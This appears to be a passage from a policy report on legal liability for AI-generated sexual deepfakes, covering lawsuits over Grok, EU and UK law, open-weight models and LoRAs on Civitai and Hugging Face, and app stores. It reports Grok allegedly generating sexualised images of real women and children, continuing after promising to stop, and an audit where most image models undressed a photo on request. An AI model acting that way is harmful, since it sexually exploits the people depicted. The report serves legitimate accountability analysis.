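| Main claims | Defective product, negligence, public nuisance, unjust enrichment | Defective product, negligence, public nuisance, misuse of likeness, defamation, intrusion | Producing and distributing CSAM, trafficking, defective product, negligence, public nuisance |
| Latest reported step | July: judge refused to delay a transfer to Texas | September: judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas | July: new plaintiffs and a new defendant |

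St. Clair alleges that Grok produced an image of her as a child in a string bikini and others of her as an adult in explicit poses. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, she says that Grok promised to stop when she asked, but that xAI then retaliated by generating many more images and cutting off her income from X.

*Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the first Doe plaintiff's account. She posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January and found a bikini version from Grok the next day. The picture stayed up for three days without an AI label, more than a hundred people viewed it, and X refused to remove it. An ordinary bikini picture falls outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, but many of her claims do not depend on nudity. A man from New Jersey later joined the suit over two altered versions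 of a shirtless photo.

The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that a man they knew made child sexual abuse material from their photos with an app that used xAI's technology under licence. Two more women joined the suit in July. One of them, Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one photo taken when she was about 11. xAI allegedly sent only one report about her to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, without the images or the stepfather's IP address. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports these details. The amended complaint also names Stability AI, which makes the open-weight Stable Diffusion models. Stability AI replied that it has "implemented robust safeguards".

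Because the images show children, the Tennessee plaintiffs can sue under a federal statute known as Masha's Law, which lets victims of CSAM crimes claim $150,000 without proving the amount of their loss. They must show that xAI acted knowingly, and xAI could argue that its software made the pictures without any employee seeing them. In *Bouck*, Meta similarly argued that it did not know about the scam advertisements because software reviewed them. Seeborg rejected that argument because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserves a more careful answer.

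The plaintiffs may have included the trafficking claim partly because Section 230 has an exception for some civil trafficking suits. They would have to persuade the court that altering a girl's photo can amount to trafficking, and that xAI knowingly benefited from it.

### Terms of service and the choice of court

Much of the first year's litigation has been about which court should hear the cases. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in the federal court for northern Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was a form of "judge shopping" because X's headquarters are not in that district.

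St. Clair sued xAI in New York, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas for breaking its terms of service. She has called that suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). In January, the federal judge in New York refused her request for an emergency order against xAI. In July, the judge also refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas while St. Clair asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

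xAI has done less well in California. It argued that three of the Doe plaintiffs had accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. They added that the New Jersey man had opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. xAI also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused both requests on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable.

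Grok has its own terms, and in August another judge in the same district found in *Skaggs v. X.ai* that a user had never validly agreed to them. The notice sat below the sign-up buttons in small, pale type, according to Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*. The case concerned the privacy of a user's conversations, so it does not decide whether X's terms bind the people in Grok's pictures.

The choice of court can affect the result. Texas requires anyone who alleges a defective design to prove that a safer alternative existed, while California is more favourable to plaintiffs. X's terms also limit a user's recovery to the greater of $100 or six months of fees, although courts may refuse to apply such a limit to serious wrongdoing.

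Terms of service cannot bind someone who never agreed to them. A child whose photo a stranger uploaded to an app has no contract with xAI and can sue wherever the law otherwise allows. The women who had X accounts are in a weaker position, even though having their photos on X exposed them to the @Grok account.

### Proving that the design was defective

Under New York law, a plaintiff must show that the product was not reasonably safe as designed and that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. Baldocchi explains that the jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. In practice, she also needs to show that a safer design was feasible. In California, she can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused her injury. If she shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's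 benefits outweigh its risks.

A plaintiff who claims that Grok is defective must first persuade the court that it is a product. Martin, Chalos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Action Complaint*, the original Tennessee filing, that xAI distributes Grok through app stores and sells it to the public for personal use. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that a chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, as opposed to the ideas it expressed. It should not matter that the person in the picture never used Grok, because US courts generally let bystanders sue over defective products, as when a pedestrian is hit by a car with bad brakes.

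The plaintiffs' strongest point is the evidence that a safer design was available. Rios lists safeguards that competitors were using, such as filtering training data and checking finished pictures. She also quotes xAI's published instructions to the model, under which it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless another instruction applied. In Reuters' January test, rival services refused requests like those Grok fulfilled.

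xAI's January restrictions on the @Grok account sharply reduced its output of sexualised pictures, which also shows that a safer version was possible. US evidence rules normally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, but she can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

Causation is harder to prove. Rios's allegation that each missing safeguard would on its own have prevented the deepfakes is too strong. To use invented figures, if checking finished pictures would have blocked 95 of every 100 requests like the one that produced a woman's image, it would more likely than not have blocked hers, which is enough in a civil case. If filtering the training data would have blocked only 30 in 100, she could not prove her case with that safeguard alone, although it would have spared many other women.

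xAI could add that a determined user would have made the picture elsewhere. That may be true of some users, but another service would not have published the result in a reply to the woman's own post.

The company can also blame users for breaking its rules. This defence usually fails in product cases if the misuse was foreseeable, and xAI's own privacy assessment suggests it was. xAI may also invoke the First Amendment, as it has against Minnesota's nudification law. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

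### Negligence, public nuisance and privacy

Strict liability traditionally compensates physical injury and property damage, but these plaintiffs mostly describe fear, humiliation and distress, which is partly why they bring other claims. For negligence, they have to show that xAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. The Tennessee plaintiffs argue that the duty arises because the danger was foreseeable. They allege that xAI advertised "spicy" content, received direct reports about altered photos of children, and instructed Grok to "assume good intent" when requests mentioned teenagers or girls. If they prove those facts, xAI could not plausibly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

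A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The claim appeals to plaintiffs because a court can order the defendant to end the nuisance, here by installing safeguards that protect everyone. Companies usually reply that disputes about products belong in product liability, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court agreed in 2021 when it threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer. California courts have been more receptive and held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That conduct resembles the allegation about "spicy" mode.

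The claims over likeness fit the facts less well. California's right-of-publicity statute covers the use of a person's likeness on products or in advertising, with damages of at least $750. xAI did not choose these women's faces to sell subscriptions, so the plaintiffs have to argue that a customised picture of them is itself the product. A defamation claim requires viewers to take the picture as a statement of fact. The missing AI label helps the first Doe plaintiff, since ChatGPT's warnings were part of the reason OpenAI won *Walters*. But a viewer who saw Grok post the picture in answer to a request would have known it was fake.

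Asato's claim relies on privacy and data protection law. In a defence dated 29 October, xAI said it had removed some images, including a video of her "being chloroformed". It argued that she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the remaining images because reasonable viewers would see them as fictitious and implausible. It also denied breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", Claims Journal reported.

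The argument about realism is reasonable for an absurd cartoon but much weaker for a convincing nude that carries a label. A picture can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake, especially when colleagues and relatives see it. The point about prompts is true but answers only part of Asato's case, which also concerns how the company designed and trained Grok. She wants an order requiring permanent technical measures against manipulated images of her. The company says she is not entitled to one.

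### The EU's new product liability rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not help anyone whom Grok depicted in January. It covers software, including online services, so plaintiffs will not have to argue over whether an app is a product, as they do in the US. A company that keeps control of its software also remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce. A major new version released after the deadline could count as a new product.

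The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. The user's part in the abuse does not reduce the company's liability to her, although the company can try to recover money from the user. Terms of service cannot exclude this liability.

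The directive also helps claimants get evidence that only the company holds. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, such as test results or records of refused requests. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company rebuts the presumption. The court must also presume a defect when the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A claimant could argue that the AI Act's new ban on intimate images is such a requirement, but courts have yet to decide this.

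The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a woman who needs treatment for depression after finding a fake nude of herself could claim for therapy costs and lost earnings, and for her suffering if national law allows it. If she were deeply embarrassed but not ill, she could not claim under the directive, because its preamble states that a privacy violation does not trigger liability by itself. She would have to rely on the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress without a diagnosis, or on national privacy law. The directive therefore excludes many people depicted in these images, even when the generator is undisputedly unsafe.

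The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model without charge is exempt. A company's free release may still be commercial if, for example, the company collects users' personal data in exchange and uses it for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. If a business builds a volunteer's free model into its own paid service, the business, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the whole service.

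## Open-weight models and the sites that host them

When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there is no service to regulate or sue. That leaves the developer that published the model, the people who adapted it and the sites that store the files.

### Why downloading changes the question

A model's trained parameters, or weights, are a file of numbers. Most of a commercial service's safeguards are separate programs that the company runs on its own servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those programs.

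Filtering the training data affects the weights, so a user can't switch it off. But further training can add what the developer left out. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers to go with them. One person can make a LoRA, and thousands of others can add it to their own copies of the model.

A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, so people can keep using it after the developer releases a safer one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on the hosting site Hugging Face over two years later.

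People also publish copies with the safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models labelled this way on the site in July 2026. The article is about cyberattacks and does not give the number of these models that make images, but it shows how routinely people undo a developer's safety work.

### Counting the models of real people

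Hawkins and colleagues first studied Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where uploaders give their files searchable tags. They collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant that it made photorealistic images of a real person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five of the models were LoRAs.

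Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, 14 of them adult performers.

The models came from 2,804 accounts. About half uploaded one model each, so the other half supplied about 96% of the models, and the most active account uploaded 975. Users could tip creators in the site's own currency, but the tips were worth only about $1,500 in total, so they can't explain much of the uploading.

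The researchers then compared Civitai with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. They searched both sites for variants of two popular open-weight families, Stable Diffusion from Stability AI and Flux from Black Forest Labs. They excluded little-used files and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to see which were meant to depict an identifiable person.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
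|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, models of real people | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux variants examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, models of real people | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the models of real people depicted women. Uploads of such models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of the Flux LoRAs on the site depicted real people.

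Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photos to make a model, though some of the most popular models used about 200. According to one tutorial, a model can be made in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The researchers did not test these figures by training models themselves.

For ethical reasons they did not generate any images either, so they inferred the models' purpose from sexual words in tags and descriptions, suggestive usernames, and subjects known for adult work. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Of the 15,349 models in the comparison, 257 had names suggesting both a real person and sexual content, usually because the person was an adult performer.

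The tags are a poor measure of intent and could mislead in both directions. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual words, while "sexy" might describe a portrait in evening dress. The tags therefore do not establish that most of the nearly 35,000 models are sexual, as Ding and colleagues describe them. A file that reproduces a woman's face can be used for a nude as well as for a portrait, so its label is weak evidence of what people did with it. Download counts don't measure abuse either, because one person may download many files and each file can produce any number of images.

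The counts also leave out files that people made at home or shared privately. The comparison may understate downloads from Hugging Face, which reports only monthly figures, while Civitai reports lifetime totals.

A gap in Civitai's rules helps explain the numbers. The rules banned "mature or suggestive" pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by illustrating the file with a picture of the person clothed. The site was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for CSAM, and the researchers found no model meant to produce realistic pictures of minors. This is some evidence that upload checks work when a host tries, although the researchers would also have missed a file with an innocent name.

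### Civitai's ban and the reuploads

Payment companies soon made Civitai change its rules. Earlier in 2025 it had stopped creators from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site announced in May that card payments would stop on the 23rd.

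On 22 May Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person, even ones suitable for children. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment partners and had to be finished that week. The company also blamed new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The US president had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act three days before the notice.

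Users saved many of the files before they disappeared. By July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how company decisions affect misuse, describes this as a coordinated effort and notes that the files broke Hugging Face's rules. Hugging Face deleted some but not all of the reported models, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

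The 5,000 files are about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai seven months earlier, so most of the collection did not reappear in that batch. Copies may survive elsewhere. People looking for a model of a particular woman also lost the place where they could search for one by name and see samples.

Some of the sharing may have moved to 4chan, the anonymous forum. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that posts sharing tools for making these images spiked there in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have caused the spike. The spike was brief and came two months after the ban, so other causes are possible.

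Models can also remain available after a site deletes them. In early 2026 Cui and colleagues analysed the models that 4chan users were sharing and found 864 LoRAs of specific people. Almost all the sexual models they examined came from one public archive that keeps files other sites have removed. Of the models shared through it, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had been deleted there at least once. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models from being published rather than deleting them later.

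The 63% figure shows that deletion is unreliable for the files people most want to keep. It doesn't mean that most deletions fail, because the sample includes only models that somebody saved and then linked to, and so leaves out any that vanished for good. The 99.6% figure is more encouraging, because two companies' upload rules could have affected nearly every model in the sample.

### Hugging Face as a host and an operator

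As of July 2026, Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content made "without explicit consent" and all sexual content involving minors. The site also lets people publish small web apps, called Spaces, that run a model, so a visitor can edit a photo in the browser without downloading anything. Many of these apps run on Hugging Face's own computers, and for those the company is closer to a generation service than to a file host.

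In *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Hugging Face apps (Spaces) that output images or video. Only 3% of the apps checked the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded photo. The researchers then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing apps to undress an AI-generated woman, using one simple request and making no effort to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied.

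Finally, they published image-editing apps of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable.

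Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their apps as sexual, but that doesn't follow. People refused by mainstream services may be especially likely to try an unknown editor, and most people with innocent requests have no reason to look for one. It was also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. The result still undermines any claim that misuse of such apps is too rare for a host to anticipate.

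Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the audit on 30 July, in a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published. According to the letter, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. The company's argument has some merit, because Spaces run code that strangers wrote, and a filter for one app may not fit another. But the abuse was concentrated in image-editing apps that run on Hugging Face's computers, and the company could require a check on finished pictures in every one of them. That would be a much smaller task than filtering the whole site.

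According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

### Tools built for abuse

Much technical advice on preventing these images assumes that the company involved wants to prevent them. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) tested that advice against tools built for abuse, namely open-source face-swapping models and the nearly 200 nudification programs that use them. They compared these tools with the methods in a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found three gaps.

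The NIST report gives a lot of attention to transparency measures such as watermarks, labels and records of an image's origin. These help against political fakes, which depend on deceiving people, but they do little for the woman in a fake nude. Many nudification programs already label their output, and Ding and Suresh cite a survey in which labelling sexual deepfakes as fictional did not make people think they were less wrong.

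The second gap comes from treating children and adults alike. A developer can remove known CSAM from its training data by matching it against existing databases. No comparable database exists for intimate images of adults, and a picture doesn't show whether the adult in it consented. The closest equivalent is StopNCII's list, which covers only pictures that people have submitted.

Third, keyword filters and tests with hostile prompts are designed for models that take written requests, but many purpose-built tools need only a photo. Their makers also don't want to install filters, since the tools are made to produce these images.

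This third gap limits what any duty on large developers can achieve, but the paper draws the line between corporate models and malicious tools too sharply. It appeared in April 2025, before the Grok surge, which involved a large company's tool. Much of what people shared on 4chan in 2026 was also small add-ons to models that well-funded companies had published. The model developer's decisions before release still matter for such tools, whereas the law can do little about a purpose-built program except punish its maker and press the businesses that support it.

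### What developers could do before release

The most common proposal is to filter sexual pictures out of the training data. A developer that wants its model to draw adult nudity could instead remove pictures of children, so that the model has less material from which to produce CSAM. Neither method is fully effective, since some models have still produced CSAM after filtering.

Filtering affects people who use a downloaded model unchanged, because the model will draw naked bodies badly. The effect weakens once one skilled person publishes a LoRA add-on that restores the ability, which is why Hawkins and colleagues doubt that filtering can do much. How long the effect lasts therefore depends partly on the sites that host these add-ons. Banning all of them would also remove tools for lawful erotic art, so hosts would have to decide which ones to allow.

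A filter that comes with the model but sits outside the weights is even less durable. Few Spaces checked their pictures, and most of those that did used a filter supplied with Stable Diffusion. The developers of the other apps had either left out such a filter or never had one, even though their code was public and many probably had no abusive purpose.

A second proposal is for the developer to fine-tune the model a little before release, as a hostile user might, and measure how much effort it takes to restore what the filter removed. The test would not itself prevent misuse, and requiring models to pass it might block almost every capable open-weight model, since learning a new face from a few photos is one of the ordinary uses of fine-tuning. It would be more useful as a record of what the developer knew. If a developer's own test had restored realistic nudity in ten minutes, the developer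 could hardly call it unforeseeable when users did the same.

Staged release, the third proposal, means offering the model through the developer's own service first and publishing the weights later, if at all. During the first stage, the developer can see what people request and fix problems for everyone at once. The developer loses this control once the weights are published, so the benefit is a better-informed decision about whether to publish them. A developer under commercial pressure may treat the first stage as a formality unless someone outside the company sees the results.

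Hawkins and colleagues also suggest watermarks that identify the base model. These could help investigators connect a nudification service to the model behind it, although users can remove them from a model they control, and the watermarks do not help the person depicted.

### What hosting sites could do

A host can refuse a model file before it becomes public. Hawkins and colleagues propose requiring anyone who uploads a model of a real person to show evidence of that person's consent. This is easier than checking consent for every image, because there is only one file to check and the uploader has usually named the person. Uploaders could leave out the name, but that would make the file harder to find.

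Hosts could also ban people who repeatedly break the rules. About 1,400 accounts supplied 96% of Civitai's "Celebrity" models, so a limit of one violation per account would have affected most of the collection. Some of those people would have opened new accounts, and no study has measured how many.

Limits on search are milder than a ban. Civitai tried them, but its ban followed so soon that their effect is hard to judge. They probably discourage people who are browsing but make little difference to those who follow a link from a forum. Keyword searches are also an imprecise way to find bad files. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found more than 29,000 models on Hugging Face and Civitai by searching for words associated with this material, but some of those words are so common that the total must include many harmless files.

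Removal on notice has the same weakness for models as for images, because the person depicted has to know that the file exists. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images, and a LoRA isn't an image, so the 48-hour removal duty would apply only to explicit sample pictures on the file's page, and the host could leave the file itself online.

Finally, hosts could match model files as platforms match pictures. A host that deletes a model would add the file's exact hash to a shared list, and other hosts would refuse uploads with that hash. Had Civitai and Hugging Face done this in 2025, Hugging Face could have automatically blocked unaltered copies of the 5,000 files. Exact hashes would miss altered files, and the operators of the public archive that Cui and colleagues describe would have no reason to join. But the system would cost little, and unlike StopNCII, it would not require victims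 to submit anything. Loading each new file and checking whose face it produces would catch altered copies, but it would cost more and involve face recognition.

### How EU law treats open releases

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the Act. The exemption does not apply to systems that fall under Article 5, which contains the new ban on intimate-image systems. Many open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because their licences restrict how people may use them.

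Other parts of the Act may protect some developers. Article 5 applies to AI "systems", and the Act's preamble treats a model alone as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds something like a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has not put a system on the market, though no court has decided the point. But the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, mentions "open-source releases" when it discusses how providers should correct misuse, which suggests that legislators expected the ban to reach at least some such releases.

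The Act also covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, though the product itself can be free. A company that gives away a model to promote its business is probably covered, but a hobbyist who uploads a LoRA of an actress probably isn't, so national criminal law would have to deal with that case.

For a general-purpose system, the ban applies only if the abusive output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The European Union does not define those words in the amending regulation, and for open-weight models a great deal depends on them. Consider three things a user might do:

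- **Leave a bundled filter off.** This changes nothing in the model, and a court could easily find it insignificant.
- **Add a LoRA that someone else has published.** This takes little skill, but the user is adding a component that the developer did not supply.
- **Train a new LoRA.** This changes how the model behaves more clearly than the other two, although tutorials have made it fairly easy.

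If "significant" refers to the user's effort, even the third might not count as a significant modification, and developers would be responsible for much of what people do with their models. If it refers to the change in the model, developers would be responsible for the first and perhaps not for the others. The second reading fits the word "technical" better and holds developers responsible for what they released. But it would let a developer publish a model that can undress people in images once a user installs a popular add-on. A sensible middle position would also hold developers responsible for add-ons that were already in wide use when they released the model, since they could have tested for them.

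A provider only has to correct misuse through measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, so an open-weight developer would not have to recall copies. It might have to fix the next version or stop offering the faulty one on its official page.

Article 5 prohibits placing a system on the market, and a site that only stores someone else's file probably doesn't do that. Such a site's main duties in the EU come from the Digital Services Act's rules on notices. It is less clear whether the author or Hugging Face counts as the provider of a Space.

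### The UK's exemption for storage

Someone who makes a LoRA for undressing a particular woman in images clearly falls within Britain's new offence of making or supplying a generator of intimate images. The site that stores the file has a separate protection under section 66K of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, added by the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

Section 66K defines "internet service provider" to include anyone who provides a service over the internet, so it covers model hosting sites. A host does not commit the offence by storing a file that a user supplied if the host did not know at the time that the file was or contained such a generator. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the file or block access to it. The section does not specify how many hours the host has to do this.

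If a woman sends a host proof that a file with her name on it makes nude pictures of her, the host then knows what the file does and loses the protection unless it takes the file down. The effect of a general warning is less clear. After the AI Forensics audit, Hugging Face knew that popular image-editing models would undress people, but that may not amount to knowing that each model is a "generator" under the law, which refers to a thing "for" creating such images. Even without the protection, prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would think the host supplied the file for that use.

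The exemption doesn't require hosts to search their files, and a host that never checks them will seldom know what they are. A host that does check is protected only if it acts promptly on what it finds. This is reasonable for a criminal offence, since a person shouldn't go to prison over a file they knew nothing about, but it is a weak safety rule because it gives careless hosts little reason to look. A regulator could separately require hosts to check uploads, with fines instead of prison as the penalty.

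The exemption in section 66K covers storing information, not running a model for visitors. If Hugging Face's computers produce the picture, the company may not be able to rely on the exemption for that part of its business. It could still argue that it took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse, but that would be difficult given the finding that only 3% of Spaces check their output.

A few US states also regulate the tools used to make these images. Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the technology lacked reasonable safeguards. A Tennessee law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce tools designed to make the material it prohibits. A general open-weight model is much more exposed under the Arkansas law, which depends on how people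 have used a tool rather than what it was designed for. Ding and colleagues read Minnesota's nudification law as covering apps and websites but not models themselves.

### What open release is worth

Restrictions on open-weight models would affect many people who have nothing to do with abuse. Artists, teachers, architects and advertisers use these models because they can be adapted to a particular style or subject. People can edit family pictures at home without sending them to a company. Small firms can build products without depending on a few large suppliers, and researchers can examine a model directly. AI Forensics itself used open-weight models to review code and classify requests in its audit of Hugging Face.

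*Deepfakes on Demand* found that about 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants it examined depicted real people. A ban on models of real people without their consent would have left most of these files available, whereas a ban on open weights would have removed them all. The narrower ban would still burden some people, such as satirists, but the Civitai figures suggest that satire was a small part of the trade in models of real people.

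Opponents of new duties also argue that they would come too late. SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, and Flux were the base for about 65% of the LoRAs that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan. These models already make convincing pictures, and nobody can recall them. On this view, a strict rule for the next model would burden its developer without protecting anyone.

This argument is right about the past and about skilled, determined users, but it is much weaker as a case against all new duties. Uploads to Civitai jumped when Flux came out, which suggests that a better model increases the supply of deepfake tools even when older ones are freely available. Some increase was inevitable because Flux was popular for every purpose, but models of real people also became a growing share of Flux LoRAs.

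Making these images has also become easier. The models in *Deepfakes on Demand* usually needed someone to collect photos of each woman and train an add-on for her. Most of the leading image-editing models that AI Forensics tested in 2026 could undress a person from a single photo, with no training. A developer's decision whether to publish such a model therefore makes a real difference to what unskilled people can do, regardless of which models others have already downloaded.

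Many users do not run models at home. The people who sent requests to AI Forensics' apps wanted a free browser tool, and many 4chan users asked others to make pictures for them. Hosts can make this kind of casual use harder.

Duties on hosts also avoid part of the futility problem, because a LoRA of a particular woman does not exist until somebody makes it. Old copies of Flux don't contain the face of a student whom a classmate decides to target next year. A host can't stop the classmate from training the file and keeping it at home, but a site that refuses his upload can stop the file from spreading there before any copies exist.

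The fairest way to judge a developer's new model is to compare it with the open-weight models people can already download. Strict duties would achieve little if the new model makes abuse no easier than Flux does. But if it removes a step that used to require skill, the developer should have to show that the model's safeguards survive the ordinary changes users make, or keep the weights on its own servers until they do.

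## App stores, payment firms and other suppliers of nudification services

A nudification service that wants paying customers has to be easy to find, keep its website or app running and collect money. It usually relies on ordinary companies for each of these, and those companies often have rules against this kind of business. Pressure on these suppliers can work even if nobody identifies the operator, but it doesn't stop people from making the images on their own computers.

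### What each supplier knows and can do

Indicator's 2025 audit of 85 nudification websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 54 let customers sign in with a Google account. The audit is also the source of the $36 million revenue estimate, which is rough. Indicator used traffic and prices to estimate that 18 sites earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months. The $36 million is the top of that range, doubled to cover a year.

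The suppliers differ in what they can see and in how much a service loses when one of them drops it.

| Supplier | What it can see | How fast it can act | How easily the service replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app, its description and the developer's account; staff can test it | Hours | Hard on iPhones, though the developer can return under a new name or use a website |
| Advertising network | The advertisement, the page it leads to and who paid | Before the advertisement runs | Fairly easily, with new accounts |
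| Search engine | The site's public pages and what people search for | Days | Hard, but links on forums also bring customers |
| Web host | The customer's account and public site, but not always the pictures | Days | Easily; there are many hosts, and some ignore complaints |
| Sign-in provider | Which site uses its login button | Minutes | Very easily, with an email address and password |
| Card payment firm | The seller's name, bank and sales, but no pictures | Days to weeks | Hard; cryptocurrency works but puts off casual buyers |

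A supplier that acts quickly may still do little to stop a nudification service. Google could switch off a site's login button in minutes, and the site would lose only a convenience. Card companies are slower, but there are few of them and most customers have no other easy way to pay. That is why losing its card processor pushed Civitai to ban models of real people.

### What the app store counts include

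The Tech Transparency Project, a US nonprofit that investigates large technology companies, examined Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. Its researchers searched the stores, downloaded the apps that came up and tried to use them to remove the clothes from pictures of women who do not exist. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports the January results, *Dangerous by Design* the April ones and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* the October ones. The download and revenue figures are lifetime totals from AppMagic, an analytics firm.

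| 2026 | What the researchers searched with | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue | Apps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Explicit search terms and a list from CNBC | 64 (38 of them in both stores) | 705 million | $117 million | Apple 27, Google 31 |
| April | Seven terms, testing the first ten results for each | About 40% of the results | 483 million | $122 million | Apple 15, Google 7 |
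| October | Fourteen terms, on accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Apple 25, Google 6 |

The April downloads and revenue come from IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

The October list is about twice as long as January's, but its apps earned 33 times as much revenue, so it almost certainly includes some very popular general-purpose apps. The project counted any app that could show a person fully or partly naked or add a bikini or lingerie. It did not say how many of the 135 could produce full nudity, and Apple disputed the label for some editing apps, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). The revenue covers everything the apps sold, including ordinary photo and video editing, so it is a poor estimate of what people spend on undressing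 others, which could be a small part of the total.

The apps earned the $3.9 billion, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, an opinion article by a campaigner (Sherman, 2026), describes it as Apple and Google's earnings. The stores take a cut of up to 30%, so their share was at most about $1.2 billion, and the part that came from abuse was smaller still. Even so, the stores have a financial reason to be slow to remove apps, since every removal costs them commission.

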